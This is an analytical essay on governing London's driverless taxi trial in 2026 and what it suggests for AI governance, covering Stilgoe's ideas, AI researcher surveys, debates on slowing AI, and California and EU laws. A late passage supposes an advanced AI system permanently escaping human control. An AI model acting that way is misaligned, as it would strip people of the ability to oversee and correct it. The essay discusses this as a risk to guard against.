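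Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so a small trial is more informative if someone records them. Stilgoe gave evidence to the Assembly's transport committee on 9 June 2026. *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that he wanted the law to make companies disclose near-misses and other incidents as well as crashes, and that he warned against letting them "mark their own homework". Nick Reed, who advises the Department for Transport on science, told the same hearing that companies knew far more about the technology than regulators did. A rule on near-misses would be the most useful addition to the London trial, but it would need to define them carefully, or companies could lower their counts as they could with California's disengagements.

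### Who decides

Companies need a permit under 2026 regulations to operate cars without a driver. The London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026) explains that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, acting for the transport secretary, can grant, change, suspend or withdraw one. The agency needs TfL's consent to issue a permit for a taxi-like service in London.

So TfL can block a service but has little control over it once it is running. *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) reported that Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the committee "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". TfL can negotiate before it consents, perhaps over numbers and areas, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce a company's promises. TfL has more power over the present trial, because Uber, the drivers and the cars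 all need ordinary private hire licences from it, so local oversight will weaken when the cars run without drivers.

The clearest weakness in both Stilgoe's proposal and the British rules is that they do not settle which elected government should prevail when two have different aims. Stilgoe writes of the state as a partner, but London has two governments. Ministers want growth, while the mayor's transport strategy calls for up to 15 percent less traffic and for 80 percent of trips to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport.

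*Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026) reported that Stilgoe told the committee he wanted ministers and TfL to have "legislative levers" to control the number of robotaxis. An economist might prefer a charge for each mile driven, with a higher rate for empty miles, because it would reduce congestion without officials having to guess the right fleet size. The mayor can already charge for the use of London's roads. A cap is simpler and would limit the shock to drivers' incomes, but it could protect existing taxi firms from competition.

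### Safe, but useful?

Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at TfL, made the most important argument at the 9 June hearing. He worried that always starting with whether the cars were safe moved people away from "the question of whether they are useful" (quoted by Visavadia). The NHS makes the same distinction between a safe drug and one worth paying for. The Act's safety principles do not settle whether the cars are useful. In the permit system, that question comes up mainly when TfL decides whether to consent, since TfL may then consider its own transport policies.

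Industry groups and ministers think it is already clear that self-driving cars are useful. BusinessLDN (2026), which represents large employers, asked for a clear route to market and said the cars would improve connections and productivity. techUK (2026), a trade body for technology companies, called for approval and predicted in July that the service would be running in London within the year. The government expected 38,000 jobs and £42 billion for the economy, figures that Auto Express quoted from Heidi Alexander, then transport secretary. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, objected that she had not explained how the jobs would arise when thousands of drivers would surely lose theirs. The objection is fair, because the number of new jobs doesn't show whether employment would rise or fall overall.

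The better argument for quick approval is that London cannot find out how the cars behave on its streets without letting them drive there. A supervised trial provides some of this evidence, but the driver may step in before anyone learns what the software would have done alone. A small trial without drivers is therefore reasonable once the supervised cars have a good record, but this argument does not justify allowing a large fleet.

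Londoners were sceptical. YouGov surveyed 1,053 of them in June for the committee, and the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) reported that 42 percent opposed the cars and 29 percent supported them. The most common worry, at 48 percent, was how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected events. Only 17 percent trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount with personal data. Neither side had a majority, so the cars are well short of the clear backing that most people in Stilgoe's survey wanted.

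The London Assembly Transport Committee published its conclusions in October in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). It had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome the service. It doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads, and had heard Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, question the companies' claims. It also pointed out that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs and that, without drivers, nobody would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in. This is awkward for the government, because under the Act it must consider what each permit would show about serving these passengers.

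The committee recommended that TfL demand data and monitor empty miles, and that ministers let TfL issue permits and limit fleets once the full Act takes effect. Its hearings were closer to Stilgoe's ideal than anything the department had done. They also answer part of Bornschlegl's objection, because the committee did more than repeat what the industry told it, and private hire drivers used the inquiry to raise fears about their livelihoods. But the committee can only advise. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported in November that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, was still lobbying ministers for more powers.

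London had time for this argument because its robotaxis were delayed. By mid-October none of the three groups planning robotaxis had applied for a permit, Wright reported, and Andy Burnham's government seemed less eager than Keir Starmer's had been. The pause was therefore partly a result of luck and politics rather than a planned stage of an experiment.

On 3 December the London Assembly called on the mayor and TfL to study a different approach, led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026), much as Ableman had proposed in June. His example was Oslo, where self-driving vehicles carry the public transport authority's livery and take people from poorly served areas to rail and bus hubs. He thought the outer boroughs would gain most in London. TfL already decides where buses run and pays private companies to operate them, so it could do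 the same with self-driving vehicles. It would then be a buyer, like the NHS, and could ask for wheelchair access or a late-night service in the contract.

That would cost public money, and it might be slow. Oslo's trials began in 2019, and Waymo has since built a fleet of thousands. Ableman told the committee that London had time, because the technology was still too expensive for companies to flood the city with cars. But Waymo was already testing about 100 cars there, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

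## What the argument means for governing AI

Stilgoe treated self-driving cars as a way to learn about machine learning in general, meaning software that picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In his 2018 paper, he called the cars a "test case for social learning in technology governance". Public argument about AI has since moved to chatbots and the general-purpose models behind them, and so has Stilgoe's attention.

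### Stilgoe's writings on AI

In 2023 Stilgoe published "We need a Weizenbaum test for AI" in Science. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to test a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, became a critic of AI after seeing how readily people confided in the program. Stilgoe's Weizenbaum test would judge AI by its effects on the world rather than by how clever it seems. Thomas Ableman raised much the same question when he asked the London Assembly whether robotaxis would be useful.

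Stilgoe published two more articles in Science in 2024, "Technological risks are not the end of the world" and "AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help". The titles sum up his position on extinction and on who should decide. A citizens' assembly brings together people picked by lot, who hear evidence and recommend a policy. Stilgoe also chairs a working group that wants to make room for such deliberation in AI research, according to Responsible AI UK's *Meet the Team*.

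Stilgoe's main recent evidence is a survey answered by 4,260 AI researchers, which he and his co-authors analysed in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, placing some under two or three headings.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 percent |
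| Misuse | 9.9 percent |
| Misinformation | 8.8 percent |
| Jobs | 7.1 percent |
| Bias | 4.5 percent |
| Alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want) | 4.0 percent |
| Inequality | 3.8 percent |
| Existential risk, such as human extinction | 3.4 percent |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1 percent |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety, which they think has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of immediate ones that affect people unequally. They want policymakers and researchers to work on the harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones.

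The table cannot support such a strong conclusion. Inequality, the main concern of Stilgoe's book, scored almost as low as extinction, and only about four people named the lack of public participation, which he has spent years trying to remedy. He would not conclude that those problems are minor. Asking people for their single greatest worry measures what comes to mind first, and a homeowner who worries most about the mortgage may still insure against fire. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

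Only about 5 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since they did so in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues think the results fit an old finding in the sociology of science, that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. But 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, while companies build the most powerful models, so the survey mostly missed the people closest to those models.

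The survey is more useful on who should decide. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and a majority thought industry had too much influence over research priorities. But the team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that people could discuss how to use AI once it existed, but not what to build. Stilgoe wants the public involved while the technology can still change.

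Many researchers were also determinists of a sort. In the survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits Stilgoe's view that talk of inevitability discourages caution, but the survey cannot show whether the belief causes the impatience or the reverse. The question also set no date, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, so a researcher could agree while expecting AGI to take a century.

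### Can anyone change AI's course?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an unusually blunt case that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their essay, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They therefore have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument is serious.

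Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that different people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and neither knew of the other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Before they had any contact, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and a concept of zero. Barnett and colleagues infer that each discovery becomes likely once its prerequisites exist, and that there is often only one efficient solution.

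They then take up counterexamples. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but coal and gas could do the same job. No country has adopted human cloning, but any advantage from it would take decades to appear. They say a fair test is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to stop their spread. They think AI would be even harder to refuse, because it could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They also argue that a government couldn't limit AI to helping workers, since a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

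The history of invention gives Barnett and colleagues' argument less support than it needs. Bell and Gray's coincidence suggests that somebody would soon have invented the telephone, but it did not determine who would own the network. Britain eventually gave most of its network to the Post Office, while in the United States a private company dominated for most of a century. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. That concession hardly matters to someone asking whether full automation will ever come, but it matters to a regulator, because a ten-year delay leaves time for many trials.

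Competition is a better argument against slowing down. If one company slows down to test its model, a less careful rival may overtake it, and the same goes for countries. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, takes this objection seriously but thinks people give up too early. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote mainly for people who fear that AI could kill everyone. She observed that many of them had spent years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

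As evidence, Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Genetic researchers halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s and then wrote rules for them. Countries have barely pursued genetically modifying humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Economic pressure can also be weak when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

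She adds that coordination does not require a world government. Nobody enforces a treaty against eating sand, because almost everyone can see it does them no good. If the people in charge of AI projects believed a certain kind of system would probably destroy them too, they would have no reason to race to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they underestimated the danger.

Her examples also have weaknesses. The strep A ban shows that a government can stop research, but many people may have died as a result, and O'Malley makes the same complaint about delaying self-driving cars. The ban also needed only one regulator to act. Human gene editing is a better parallel because many countries held back separately. But its benefits, like those of cloning, would arrive slowly, and Barnett and colleagues say that it is quick advantages that nobody can resist. Nuclear weapons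 fit both accounts. Treaties did not prevent their spread, but about eighty years after the first was built, only nine countries have them, and many others could have built them.

Much depends on how large and how quick the advantage from AI is, and on whether the leading companies and governments agree about the danger. Whether they agree can change with evidence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related point on the forum LessWrong, where he wrote that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago defends a more modest aim, "differential" development, or speeding up some technologies relative to others. Stilgoe wants something similar for transport when he asks for buses before private robotaxis.

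### Where Stilgoe and the AI safety camp disagree

Grace's view that "people make real choices about technology" could have come from Stilgoe's book. The two camps also talk to each other. In November 2017 Stilgoe went on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute (2017), which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, to discuss how to balance near-term and long-term dangers. The camps disagree about which dangers come first and how to interpret experts' forecasts.

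Grace has led several surveys that ask AI researchers for such forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes one that 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is compatible with the 3 percent in the London survey, because a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about something already happening.

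O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. The forecasts partly support this objection. The typical respondent expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by their wording. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings, though she and her colleagues acknowledge in the paper that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

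These numbers are therefore a poor basis for a timetable. They are better evidence that a large share of the field would not rule out catastrophe, and a government can ask a company to show that a model is safe without knowing the exact odds. Stilgoe's framework also gives a reason not to set future risks aside, since anticipation should cover human extinction. He has a stronger case when he says that a few prominent people should not decide which futures everyone else discusses.

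### How far cars are a guide to AI

Self-driving cars are easier to govern than most AI because they operate on public streets, where an authority can refuse permission. A company cannot teach a car to drive in London without putting it on London's streets, which is why Stilgoe, writing for Research Professional News, called this a "public display of innovation". A chatbot's maker, by contrast, can put it online and reach users in many countries on the same day. But training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which gives governments another point of control. Grace lists limits on computing power among the ways to slow AI down.

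The trial in London has at most 15 cars, and TfL or the companies could end it. An AI company can also start with a small group of users, which may reveal errors or dangerous abilities. A small release will reveal little about unemployment or political misinformation, because those effects depend on millions of people using the technology at once. AI is also harder to recall. Cruise could take all its cars off the road in October 2023, but a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back.

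Safety is also harder to measure in a general-purpose model than in a robotaxi. A robotaxi only drives passengers, so researchers could judge Waymo's cars largely by their crash rate. A general-purpose model may write software, give medical advice and keep a lonely person company within the same hour. No single rate covers all these uses, and a model that is safe for one may be dangerous for another.

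Crashes are also hard to miss. Elaine Herzberg's death left a damaged car, a police file and a record of every label the software had given her. But if a model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that software was involved. In Issues in Science and Technology, Stilgoe quotes an NTSB slogan, "Anybody's accident is everybody's accident," which can hold for AI only if somebody notices the accident.

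Regulators know less than companies about both self-driving cars and AI. Tesla held the data on Joshua Brown's crash, and AI companies hold the records of how they train and test their models. Stilgoe's complaint about companies marking their own homework could apply to either industry. But disclosure would achieve less with AI, because developers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Outside investigators would need access to the model to run their own tests.

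*What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, draws the opposite lesson from cars, arguing that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". Waymo's record supports this to some extent, because its cars have crashed much less often than human drivers, and a ban in 2018 based on fears would have kept them off the road. Yet the public can check that record largely because a federal order made companies report their crashes. Without such a requirement, a company with bad results would have little reason to disclose them.

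Waiting for results also assumes that society will survive the failures it learns from. This is the most important difference between cars and the AI that Grace fears. A faulty robotaxi can kill a few people before its owner withdraws it, but the city can still learn from the failure. If an advanced AI system permanently escaped human control, society could not try again. Stilgoe's small, reversible experiments suit most uses of AI, including nearly all of those that worried the researchers in his survey, but checks against a permanent loss of control would have to come before the experiment.

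### Who has a say

Two laws that became enforceable in 2026 give governments more say over the largest AI models, though neither requires a company to get permission before releasing one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January, requires big developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each company decides what its plan contains and when to release its models, but the state can fine it for breaking the rules. These requirements are close to the compulsory reporting Stilgoe wants for self-driving cars.

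The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks themselves, but since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a company to withdraw it. The company still decides first, and the Commission checks afterwards. In London, by contrast, driverless robotaxis need a permit before they start.

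Neither law gives ordinary people much of a role. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argued in October that the public funds and fuels AI, and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology. The political theorist Hélène Landemore notes that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future without saying how. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* offers a plan for including the public, and she has long championed citizens' assemblies, as Stilgoe does.

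An assembly could not respond to an emergency, because its members need weeks to hear evidence. It could decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and what officials may do about them, and it could ask what a new model is for. But like London's transport committee, it could only advise unless a government gave it powers.
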